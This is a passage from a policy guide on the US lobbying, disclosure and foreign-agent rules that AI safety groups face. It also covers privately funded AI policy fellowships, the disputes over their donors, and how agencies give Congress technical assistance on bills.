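Above $1.5 million, the share stays at 5% until the allowance reaches its $1 million ceiling at $17 million of spending. Smaller groups may therefore spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying, 12.5% for a $2 million charity but only 2% for a $50 million one.

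A charity can spend no more than a quarter of the allowance, here $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, as MultiState explains. If it does no grassroots lobbying, it can spend the whole $250,000 on direct lobbying.

The IRS charges a 25% tax on any excess. If the charity spent $290,000 on lobbying, it would be $40,000 over the overall limit and owe $10,000. It could also owe tax on grassroots lobbying while under the overall limit. If it spent $100,000, all of it on grassroots lobbying, it would be $37,500 over the grassroots limit and owe $9,375. It would risk losing its tax exemption only if it normally spent more than 150% of either limit over a four-year period.

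These limits are fairly generous for the work AI safety groups do in Washington. ControlAI's US briefings took about one person's time, and $250,000 would usually more than cover that. Only the lobbying share of a salary and a share of overheads count toward the limit, so a policy analyst who costs $150,000 a year and lobbies for a third of the time uses up $50,000. Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* shows that the charity has to keep records of this, so staff should note the hours when they write up a meeting.

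Under the expenditure test, volunteers' unpaid time does not count as lobbying spending, but money the charity spends training them to campaign for a bill does. Under the "substantial part" test, unpaid work may count against the charity. According to the IRS, a charity that loses its exemption under that test can also owe a tax of 5% of the year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%.

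A charity can choose the expenditure test by filing a short form, Form 5768, at any time during the tax year it wants the test to cover. Most small charities that lobby should probably file it. A very large charity might prefer the vague "substantial part" test to the expenditure test's $1 million ceiling on lobbying spending.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations to register and report their lobbying once they do enough of it to meet two tests, but it does not limit how much they can do.

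An organisation must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, or expects to. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for the organisation on lobbying over any three months. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 a quarter in lobbying income from a client. These dollar thresholds have applied since January 2025 and change with inflation every four years.

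Suppose a charity's policy employee costs $30,000 a quarter and spends 25% of their time lobbying. That comes to $7,500, so the charity doesn't have to register. If colleagues also spend $9,000 worth of time preparing material for the employee's meetings, the total rises to $16,500 and the charity must register. A researcher who flies in for two days of meetings every few months falls far below the 20% test, and a charity with no lobbyist on staff doesn't have to register, however much it spends.

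Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) explains that a nonprofit has 45 days to register after its lobbyist makes a second lobbying contact. The 45 days can start sooner, when the nonprofit hires somebody to make such contacts. Once registered, the nonprofit must report every quarter, even if it did no lobbying, until it ends the registration. The most serious penalties are a civil fine of up to $200,000 and, for people who break the law "knowingly and corruptly", up to five years in prison.

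#### Which officials it covers

On the congressional side the Act covers members and the people who work for them, for committees and for party leaders. On the executive side, according to U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, it covers:

- the president, the vice president and everyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House science and cyber offices
- officials on the Executive Schedule, such as cabinet secretaries and many agency heads
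- generals and admirals
- political appointees in confidential or policymaking jobs

Career senior executives normally aren't on the list. So talking to a career evaluator at CAISSI about a new test isn't usually a lobbying contact, but making the same pitch to the Commerce secretary is. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force hold posts senior enough to count. Anyone unsure can ask the official's office, which has to say whether the Act covers that official.

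#### An option for charities

Charities that report their lobbying spending to the IRS can use the tax definition of lobbying for executive branch contacts when they register and report under the Disclosure Act. They must still use the Act's own definition for Congress. Using the tax definition could suit a charity that mostly asks agencies to use existing powers, since most of those conversations wouldn't count as lobbying. But the charity would also have to report spending on grassroots and state lobbying, which the Act otherwise leaves out, so a charity with a big public campaign could end up reporting more.

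### Five common activities

| Activity | Lobbying under tax law, for a charity? | Lobbying contact under the Disclosure Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing congressional staff without a request | No, if nobody gives a view on specific legislation | Often yes, if it concerns legislation or federal policy |
| Asking an office to support a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Answering an RFI | Usually no | No, if it goes to the official the notice names |
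| Meeting a White House official about policy | No, unless the main purpose is to influence legislation | Yes |
| Publishing a study | Usually no, unless it urges readers to act on specific legislation | No |

The staff briefing is the hardest to classify. The Disclosure Act covers any communication about making or changing legislation or policy, even if the visitor doesn't ask for anything. A lecture on how language models work may fall outside the Act. A briefing on why current safeguards are failing, from a group known to want new ones, is much closer to lobbying, and a cautious group would count it as such.

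Whether an RFI response counts as lobbying can depend on who receives it. Sending Orpheus's draft response, with its licensing proposal, to the official named in NTIA's notice wouldn't have been a lobbying contact. But showing congressional staff a specific proposal that one supports, as Orpheus did, is probably lobbying under both disclosure and tax law. The response to NTIA might also have counted as lobbying under tax law if its main purpose was to get Congress to act.

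If a staffer emails a charity to ask what it thinks of a clause in the MONITOR Act, a written reply with the specific information requested isn't a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The reply may still be direct lobbying under tax law, which exempts technical advice only when a committee or other official body asks for it in writing, so one staffer's email doesn't qualify. A charity whose expert is going to testify should therefore ask the committee for a written invitation, and the expert should stick to the questions in it.

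Even an exempt communication can add to a group's lobbying total under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Asking for a meeting isn't a lobbying contact, but the time spent asking counts if the meeting is for lobbying. Research that a group does for use in such a meeting also counts.

### Studies that take a side

The exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research lets a charity publish a study that supports a bill and give it to congressional staff without counting any of the cost as lobbying. It is the most useful exception for think tanks. A nonpartisan study can still reach a firm conclusion, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds.

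The regulation's examples are about pesticides. In one, a study concludes that a pesticide is extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study still qualifies because it also covers the pesticide's advantages and doesn't tell readers to contact anyone. It would no longer qualify if it added "You should write to the undecided committee members". A fact sheet that leaves out experiments that contradicted its conclusion doesn't qualify either.

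For an AI safety group, this means a study supporting the FRONTIER Act should properly address the costs of compliance and the risk of slowing American companies. The group also can't send the study only to people interested in one side. Sending it to Trahan's office, Obernolte's office and the bill's critics would be safer and more persuasive.

If an organisation later uses a study in a public campaign, the research costs can count as grassroots lobbying. In another of the regulation's examples, an organisation spends $5,000 on a report meant mainly for a lobbying campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact their legislators. Both the $5,000 and the cost of the mailing count as lobbying. If the organisation had first sent the report to universities and newspapers without the letter, only the cost of the later mailing would have counted. Research costs from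 more than six months before the campaign don't count.

### Foundations and 501(c)(4) groups

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face much stricter lobbying rules than other charities and can't choose the expenditure test. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) classes anything they spend on lobbying as a "taxable expenditure", with exceptions that include nonpartisan analysis. The initial tax is 20% of the amount, which in practice stops foundations from paying for lobbying.

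Foundations can still support charities that lobby. A foundation can give a public charity general funding, provided it doesn't earmark any of the money for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project, up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget. If a project on incident reporting costs $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying, a foundation could give up to $180,000. The charity would need to raise the remaining $20,000 elsewhere, so even small unrestricted donations can be valuable.

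A group organised under section 501(c)(4) to promote "social welfare" can spend any amount on lobbying that serves that purpose. Its donors generally can't deduct their gifts. It can also do some election work, whereas the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) confirms that charities can't take part in political campaigns at all. A charity couldn't have endorsed Tom Kean Jr., for example, as the Center for AI Policy did.

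A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors publicly. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes how the AI safety group Public First Action used this structure to pass at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees. This is legal, but officials who hear from such a group may reasonably ask who funds it.

A 501(c)(4) that lobbies can't receive federal grants, loans or awards. It may still be able to enter a research agreement with NIST that involves no federal money, though it should check before starting work. Many organisations avoid the problem by running a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, with separate accounts.

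Charities also can't spend federal money on lobbying. In September 2025 Trump told the attorney general and other agency heads to investigate whether grantees were breaking this rule, according to Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies*.

### Groups based abroad

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence US policy on behalf of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and file public reports, unless an exemption applies. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that the principal can be any foreign individual or organisation, not just a government, so a charity in London qualifies.

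An American group becomes the London charity's agent if it acts at the charity's order or request, or under its direction or control. A foreign donation alone doesn't meet this test, but a grant that requires the group to visit particular offices and ask for particular things might. The same question arises if the charity sends its own employee to Washington.

A group working for a foreign organisation that isn't a government or political party may be able to register under the less burdensome Disclosure Act instead. It can register voluntarily even if its lobbying is below the thresholds. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) suggests that people working with foreign nonprofits and donors consider this route, because the Justice Department has narrowed another exemption they used to rely on. The Clerk's guidance says the route is for agents of foreign commercial entities, so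 a nonprofit should get advice before relying on it. The group must also tell officials in any written lobbying contact that its client is foreign.

The FARA rules may soon change. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is considering a final rule that would widen some exemptions, mainly ones that companies and law firms use. The department has set no date for the rule.

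Enforcement is harder to predict. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but in September 2026 it reminded the public of the penalties, as the law firm Wiley noted in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, argues that the warning was aimed at opponents of AI and data centres. The warning came two days after Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it. In June, Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate foreign influence on the data centre debate, and complained that it had charged nobody under FARA in the network he described.

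The warning named no protest or group, so its connection to AI is Klippenstein's inference, though a plausible one. Holding a view that China also likes doesn't make anyone a foreign agent, but an AI safety group with foreign money should keep its grant agreements, and evidence that it chose its own positions, on hand.

### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes agency officials wary of joint advice from a coalition, but its duties fall on the government, so an outside group can't violate it by offering such advice. The Act doesn't apply to Congress, so a coalition can freely present a joint position there. Statements made while taking part in an official advisory committee aren't lobbying contacts under the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

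It is unclear whether the Act applies to the Super Intelligence Force. A group made up entirely of full-time federal officials is exempt, but the force has Sacks and Rice as external participants. In a similar dispute over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders made such a group an advisory committee only if they had a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice only give advice, the force can probably keep meeting in private.

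### Limits on agencies

Government employees have their own lobbying rule. *Lobbying with appropriated moneys* (18 U.S.C. § 1913) bars agencies from spending money appropriated by Congress to influence a member's vote on legislation or funding, unless Congress has expressly allowed it. Officials can still respond when a member asks, which lets agencies help with bills, and they can send Congress requests through official channels. Breaking the rule was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison until 2002, when the penalties became civil.

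The Justice Department has long read the ban as aimed mainly at large campaigns that urge the public to contact Congress. Spending laws add further limits. One stops agencies from producing pamphlets, films or broadcasts designed to support or defeat a pending bill, except when presenting them to Congress (PEER, *Ban on Indirect Lobbying*, 2020).

A CAISI official who thinks the centre needs $100 million can't spend office time helping an outside group campaign for it, and the group shouldn't ask for that help. The group can suggest that a congressional staffer ask the centre what it would do with the money, and the official can answer.

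## Fellowships, job moves and the dispute over funding

A former agency official at a think tank can help outsiders campaign for a bigger agency budget, which a serving official can't do. Former officials also know things that rarely appear in a memo, such as who really reads the drafts, why the last attempt failed, and what an office would consider a reasonable request. They lose their authority and their access to confidential material when they leave. After this year's many dismissals and new titles, some of what they know about names and reporting lines will also be out of date.

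Fellowships are designed to create such moves. An outside organisation pays an expert to spend some months in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. Most of these arrangements are uncontroversial. The sponsors listed in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) include societies of chemists, child psychiatrists and dietitians. AI fellowships attract more suspicion because some of their donors have strong views about AI, and at least one has owned a large stake in an AI company.

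### Three programmes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservatives who mostly already work in policy.

| | Horizon | TechCongress | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fellow | Horizon: $78,000 to over $190,000 a year | TechCongress: $78,000 a year for early-career fellows | The fellow's own employer, plus a $1,500 stipend from the foundation |
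| Where fellows work | Agencies, Congress and think tanks | Members' offices and committees | In their existing jobs |
| Whom they answer to | The host organisation | A senior staffer in the host office | Their own employer |
| Length | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | 10 or 12 months | Eight weeks, part-time |
| Numbers | More than 80 placed by early 2026, and 35 more planned for this year | Nearly 140 since 2015 | 20 in summer 2026 |
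| Afterwards | Over 90% move to full-time jobs in policy or government | Over two thirds stay in the public sector | No published figure |

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) includes a call for applicants in which Horizon sets out its current terms. Fellows train remotely for about three months and then decide which hosts to approach. Most get several offers. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, while more experienced ones can also choose Congress or the executive branch. Past hosts include the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Foundation for American Innovation. Horizon pays the salary, but the host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

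The number of fellows is growing quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert that it was training and placing 35 people in 2026, its largest cohort yet. Over the summer Horizon also recruited for a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk describes as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices, starting as soon as possible. Those fellows may be closer to decisions about frontier models than anyone in the regular programme.

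TechCongress fellows do much the same work as other congressional staff. According to TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, they report to someone like a legislative director, and their duties include writing legislation and preparing hearings. TechCongress says a fellow helped organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified.

TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democratic members or committee staff, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee. Nine had AI among their listed subjects, usually alongside another subject such as energy, jobs or defence, and none was listed as working on catastrophic risk. The fellow in Representative Lori Trahan's office worked on privacy, even though Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act. A visitor with a proposal on frontier models should therefore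 ask who covers that bill rather than assume it is the fellow.

**The Foundation for American Innovation** runs the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which doesn't place participants and was called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* as recently as this summer. Participants spend two or three hours a week on it, attend a weekend retreat and write a short policy memo with a mentor. Congressional staff and executive branch officials can take part, though they may need approval from their ethics office, particularly to accept the stipend. The experts it lists include Palantir's chief technology officer and the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council.

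A Senate aide and a Commerce official might attend the same sessions for eight weeks and then take what they learned back to their own offices. The listed sessions cover national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and children and the family. None is specifically about losing control of AI, so an AI safety researcher who could speak well to a conservative audience might offer the foundation a session on it.

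#### What the career figures mean

Horizon's "over 90%" covers full-time roles in policy and government, while TechCongress counts people who stay in the public sector. By a stricter measure, 35 of TechCongress' 130 fellows, about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the 2025 fellows, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres.

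These figures don't show what effect the fellowships had. Someone who applies for a year in Washington probably already wants a career there, and might have found another way in. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an early assessment written for donors, concluded that it was too soon to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People tend to credit a programme that has just paid them, which may partly explain why all the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

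Fellows are often good first contacts because they have technical knowledge and some time to read, but most leave within about a year. Anyone who works with a fellow should copy in a permanent staff member from the start, or the office may forget the proposal when the fellow leaves.

### Two careers across the channels

Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown University think tank. He held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, and now runs RAND.

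The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny hired his colleague Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with the administration's AI policy. Buchanan brought expertise that the White House would have struggled to develop quickly by itself. The news site Semafor later called him "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

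Buchanan could work in the White House without resigning from Georgetown because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, which typically keep paying them. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, a fact people tend to omit when they describe the arrangement as donors paying for officials.

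Donors do sometimes pay officials' salaries. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) cites a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a member of the White House science office who later became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. The dispute over who pays AI officials therefore began before the argument about AI safety donors and involves other donors too.

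When an administration ends, many of its specialists go back to research. Most of Biden's top AI officials took jobs at universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. This helps outside groups, because a former official can explain why a past rule was worded as it was. But much of what the last administration learned about testing and export controls is now held by people at organisations whose advice the current one may not want.

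### The case against the funders

Most of the criticism concerns Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many members of the movement think badly managed AI could cause a catastrophe.

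In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune that week, described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection was that few people knew who was paying the fellows, and that the fellows might steer Washington towards one group's worries about AI.

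Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at Horizon in more detail. Open Philanthropy had given Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and one of its senior directors had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board.

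The same article gives examples of fellows working on export controls, a policy that many effective altruists support. One supported them while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Republican Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office didn't answer when asked if the fellow had helped shape the bill.

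This is thin evidence of influence. Many national security conservatives want tight chip controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks could easily have written the same bill without a fellow. But it's reasonable to ask whether the fellow influenced the bill, and a brief answer from his office would have been enough.

The Washington Examiner also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. That describes Horizon's funding poorly, since its largest known funder is a foundation. However, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. While he held it, a policy that helped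 Anthropic could also have made him, Horizon's main backer, richer.

The charge of dependence on a few funders is stronger. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, 39% of it from Good Ventures. Another $14 million, nearly half, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors who don't have to be named. An outsider can't tell from these records how many people with different views fund Horizon.

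People who want lighter AI rules face similar complaints. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute, which encourages Democrats to regulate AI less, hadn't disclosed its board. One member was a major Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia, which could gain from the institute's work.

#### RAND and Biden's 2023 order

The most serious accusation is that RAND, a think tank, wrote part of President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND was clearly involved to some extent. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told staff that RAND's analysis had informed "a key executive action" due the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

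The dispute is over how much RAND contributed. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which included a requirement that developers share safety test results. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published while Cruz was its senior Republican.

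Cruz adds that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. The match doesn't establish who thought of each idea first, because Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and by then RAND may have known what the draft contained. Matheny's own statement is better evidence that RAND influenced the order.

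RAND's funding and Matheny's other roles made the episode look worse. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on the risks of advanced AI. That September, Anthropic announced that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee the company. He left the trust in December, after the order came out.

Some of Cruz's letter is unfair. He wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he links the order to government censorship of social media, mostly by citing unrelated RAND research on misinformation. But his main request, that RAND explain in detail what it did, was reasonable. Although governments routinely ask experts for draft language, readers of the order couldn't tell which experts had supplied language for it or who funded them.

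### How far the replies go

Defenders of the fellowships point out that government is short of technical staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress could hire these people itself, but he still considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive. Without the fellowships, many offices would probably rely more on briefings from companies, which also have money at stake.

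Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. This is a good answer to the claim that donors tell fellows what to write. A senator's legislative director can reject a fellow's draft, and the senator decides what to introduce.

It's a weaker answer to the claim that donors affect which subjects get attention. Suppose a congressional office can have a free expert on dangerous AI capabilities but would have to pay for one on AI and wages. It will probably do more work on dangerous capabilities, even if nobody instructs the fellow. AI safety groups may think this is a good result, but they should still recognise it as influence.

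Fellows hold a wider range of views than the critics suggest. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation has also hosted fellows. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. That source had an interest in saying so, but some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

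Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He noted that Trump had used the same personnel law to hire AI experts. The article doesn't accuse Buchanan of breaking a rule, and it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2024, Cruz made the broader complaint that a lawful arrangement could still tilt policy towards the funders' interests. Compliance with the rules can't settle that dispute, which is about whether the rules are strict enough.

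The funding was only partly secret, so "covert" is too strong a word for it, though "disclosed" is a little generous. Cruz's letter cites Open Philanthropy's own web pages for the RAND grants and Horizon's public list of fellows, so by mid-2024 a determined reader could connect the two. But someone meeting an aide in a senator's office would have had to know that these pages existed to make that connection.

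### Company lobbying

AI companies spend far more on influencing Washington than the fellowship programmes do. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's figures from regulatory disclosures. The four companies spent $48.5 million in that one year, while Horizon received $30.1 million in recorded grants over three years.

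A mid-level Horizon fellow receives about $150,000 a year in pay and standard stipends. Meta's lobbying budget would cover more than 170 fellows at that rate, more than Horizon has placed in its history.

The comparison is rough. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and competition, so only part of their spending belongs here, but the totals also leave out election spending. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one such network, Leading the Future. AI safety donors also fund election groups, partly through Public First Action, which passed on millions without naming its donors.

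Money spent on fellowships also buys a different kind of access from money spent on lobbying. A lobbyist gets a half-hour meeting, while a fellow is in the office every day, sees the drafts and may help write the bill, so one fellow could have more influence than a great deal of lobbying. The companies' larger budgets are a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI safety donors dominate Washington, but a fellowship programme should still explain who pays for it.

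### Rules an organisation can adopt

A fellowship programme, think tank or advocacy group can answer several of these criticisms without waiting for a change in the law.

| Rule | Criticism it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each funder's name, amount and purpose | The funding is hidden | The funders may all want the same thing |
| Publish where each fellow works and who pays | Visitors can't tell who is a fellow | Whether the fellow changed anything |
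| Limit any one funder's share of the budget | The group depends on one donor | Several donors may share an outlook |
| Refuse money from AI companies | Companies are paying to shape their own rules | A donor may own shares in those companies |
| Keep people off decisions that could enrich a funder or former employer | Conflict of interest | Influence through shared beliefs |
| Publish drafts given to officials once the decision is public | An outside group secretly wrote the policy | Classified or confidential work |

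TechCongress already follows some of the stricter rules. Its *About Us* page says it takes no corporate money, lets no funder provide more than 25% of its budget, and gives funders no say in choosing or placing fellows. In recent years, it has placed equal numbers of fellows with each party. Senator Cruz, who has been very critical of AI fellows in the executive branch, has hosted a TechCongress fellow.

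Outsiders can partly check the 25% limit. Ford Foundation's *General support and core support for organizational strengthening* records a four-year, $4.325 million grant to TechCongress, or about $1.1 million a year. If Ford pays in equal instalments, TechCongress would need an annual budget of at least $4.3 million to stay within its limit. The Packard and Hewlett foundations give much less. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000, and Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* lists one of $250,000. Outsiders would not need to make this estimate if TechCongress published its yearly budget beside a list of grants.

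Good Ventures accounts for 39% of Horizon's recorded grants, which would probably exceed a limit like that. Horizon could phase the limit in, since cutting off its largest funder at once would mean fewer fellows. It could also ask anyone who gives through a donor-advised fund to agree to be named.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, its predecessor, Lincoln, reported that 75% of its 2018 funding came from foundations, 16% from individuals and 9% from corporations, with no funder above 10%. This answers the worry about dependence, but without names a reader can't check whether a donor had an interest in a particular paper. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) told its supporters that it had launched a 501(c)(4), FAI Action, in March 2026 to work on energy and AI policy. Like other 501(c)(4)s, FAI Action doesn't have to publish its donors' names.

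Recusal rules are the hardest to write. If a fellow's main donor owns shares in Anthropic, the fellow shouldn't work on the Pentagon's dispute with the company, because the outcome could directly affect the value of the shares. A bill that makes every frontier developer report incidents poses less of a conflict, since it would put the same duty on Anthropic's competitors. Export controls fall somewhere in between. A rule that covered everything a donor cares about would leave an AI fellow hardly able to work on AI, so recusal should cover donors' financial interests, and their beliefs should be disclosed instead.

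A small AI safety group can disclose most of this in one line at the bottom of each handout: "Coefficient Giving provides 60% of our funding; we take no money from AI companies." Staffers may discount the group's advice a little if they read this at the first meeting, but they may stop taking its calls if they learn it later from a newspaper.

Congress and the agencies depend on outside funders for expertise they need every day, and no organisation's own rules can fix that. Britain dealt with part of this problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. The Hewlett Foundation says TechCongress ultimately aims to get both parties to hire technical staff themselves. If that happened, congressional offices would need fellows much less.

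## How information and proposals pass between the channels

A congressional office with no AI expert can ask an agency to check its bill. This help is called technical assistance, and outsiders rarely see it. For *Agencies as Legislators*, Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff who work on legislation and found that agencies are deeply involved in drafting and reviewing bills before Congress passes them. Congress also gets information from agencies by ordering reports, writing letters and holding hearings. Think tanks bring ideas to both Congress and the agencies.

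### Technical assistance

Patarino, Apter and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the TA leaves*, surveyed and interviewed people on both sides of the process. Practice varies a lot between agencies, but a formal request usually goes like this:

1. A member's office or a committee sends its draft bill to the agency's congressional affairs office.
2. That office passes the draft to the staff who would have to carry out the law.
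3. If those staff disagree, for example about which of them should get a new task, the congressional affairs office settles the matter or takes it to senior leaders.
4. The agency's lawyers check the answer.
5. The congressional affairs office sends it back.

Interviewees said agencies take between three weeks and three months to answer a request for help with a bill, though they can answer an urgent one in days. Agencies usually answer committee requests first, because these suggest that the bill might advance. Most agencies won't tell anyone else in Congress that they have helped, including the other party's staff on the same committee.

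An agency's answer can mix three kinds of feedback: whether the text does what the sponsor intends, whether the agency could carry it out, and whether the agency likes the idea. The sponsor needs to know which is which. If CAISSI replied that it had nobody to read 200 incident reports a month, the sponsor could add money for staff. If it replied that it preferred voluntary reporting, the sponsor could disagree. One agency marks legal comments in purple and policy comments in red to distinguish them.

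Congressional staff often want an agency's opinion as well as its technical help. Most of the agency staff whom law professor Christopher Walker interviewed for a 2015 study believed that "what congressional staffers really want is to know the agency's substantive position", according to The Regulatory Review's *When Politicians Are Not Experts, Agencies Step In*. This is awkward for officials, because they can give technical help fairly freely but need the White House's permission to state a position.

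### What the White House clears first

The president's Office of Management and Budget reviews what agencies tell Congress about legislation. Its director, Vought (2025), reminded agencies in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* that the aim is for the administration to speak "with one voice".

| What an agency sends to Congress | Does the budget office clear it? |
|---|---|
| A bill that the agency wants Congress to pass | Yes, and it can forbid the agency to send the bill |
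| Testimony or a letter about a pending bill | Yes |
| Informal talking points about a pending bill | Yes |
| A report that recommends legislation | Yes |
| A bill that the agency drafts because a member asked | No, if the agency states that the draft doesn't commit it or the administration |

The exemption in the last row comes from OMB's Circular A-19 (1979), which agencies still follow. Agencies must tell OMB about such requests while working on them and provide a copy of any written request. The White House may therefore learn about a staffer's draft even if the other party does not.

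The difference between technical help and a view on legislation is "not always self-evident", according to *Technical Assistance by Federal Agencies in the Legislative Process* (2015), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. An official who tells a staffer that a 30-day deadline is impossible is giving technical help. If the official adds that the sponsor should drop the whole section, that is a view on legislation, and the budget office may ask why it didn't see the email first.

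Agencies' answers about money get extra scrutiny. OMB (2019) listed briefings on budget-related topics among the materials it reviews. If a staffer asks CAISI what it would do with a bigger budget, the answer will probably fit the president's existing request.

The circular doesn't cover Congress's own research agencies because they are part of the legislative branch. A member who wants an assessment of CAISI that the White House hasn't cleared can ask the Government Accountability Office for one.

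### Reports, letters and hearings

Congress can order a report by writing the requirement into a law. The defence act for 2025 required the Government Accountability Office to examine the Pentagon's munitions stocks, and the office has reported that the Pentagon needs an overall plan, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Appropriations committees also put instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. These instructions usually aren't legally binding, but an agency that ignores them has to ask the same committee for money the next year.

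A reporting requirement could reveal some of what CAISSI learns from its unpublished tests of American models. A group could offer a committee one sentence requiring the centre to report each year how many unreleased models it tested, in how many it found serious problems, and what the developers did about them. A classified annex could hold the details. The requirement should cover only facts, because a report that recommends legislation has to go through clearance. The report could still arrive late or contain little, and the committee would have to follow up with the centre.

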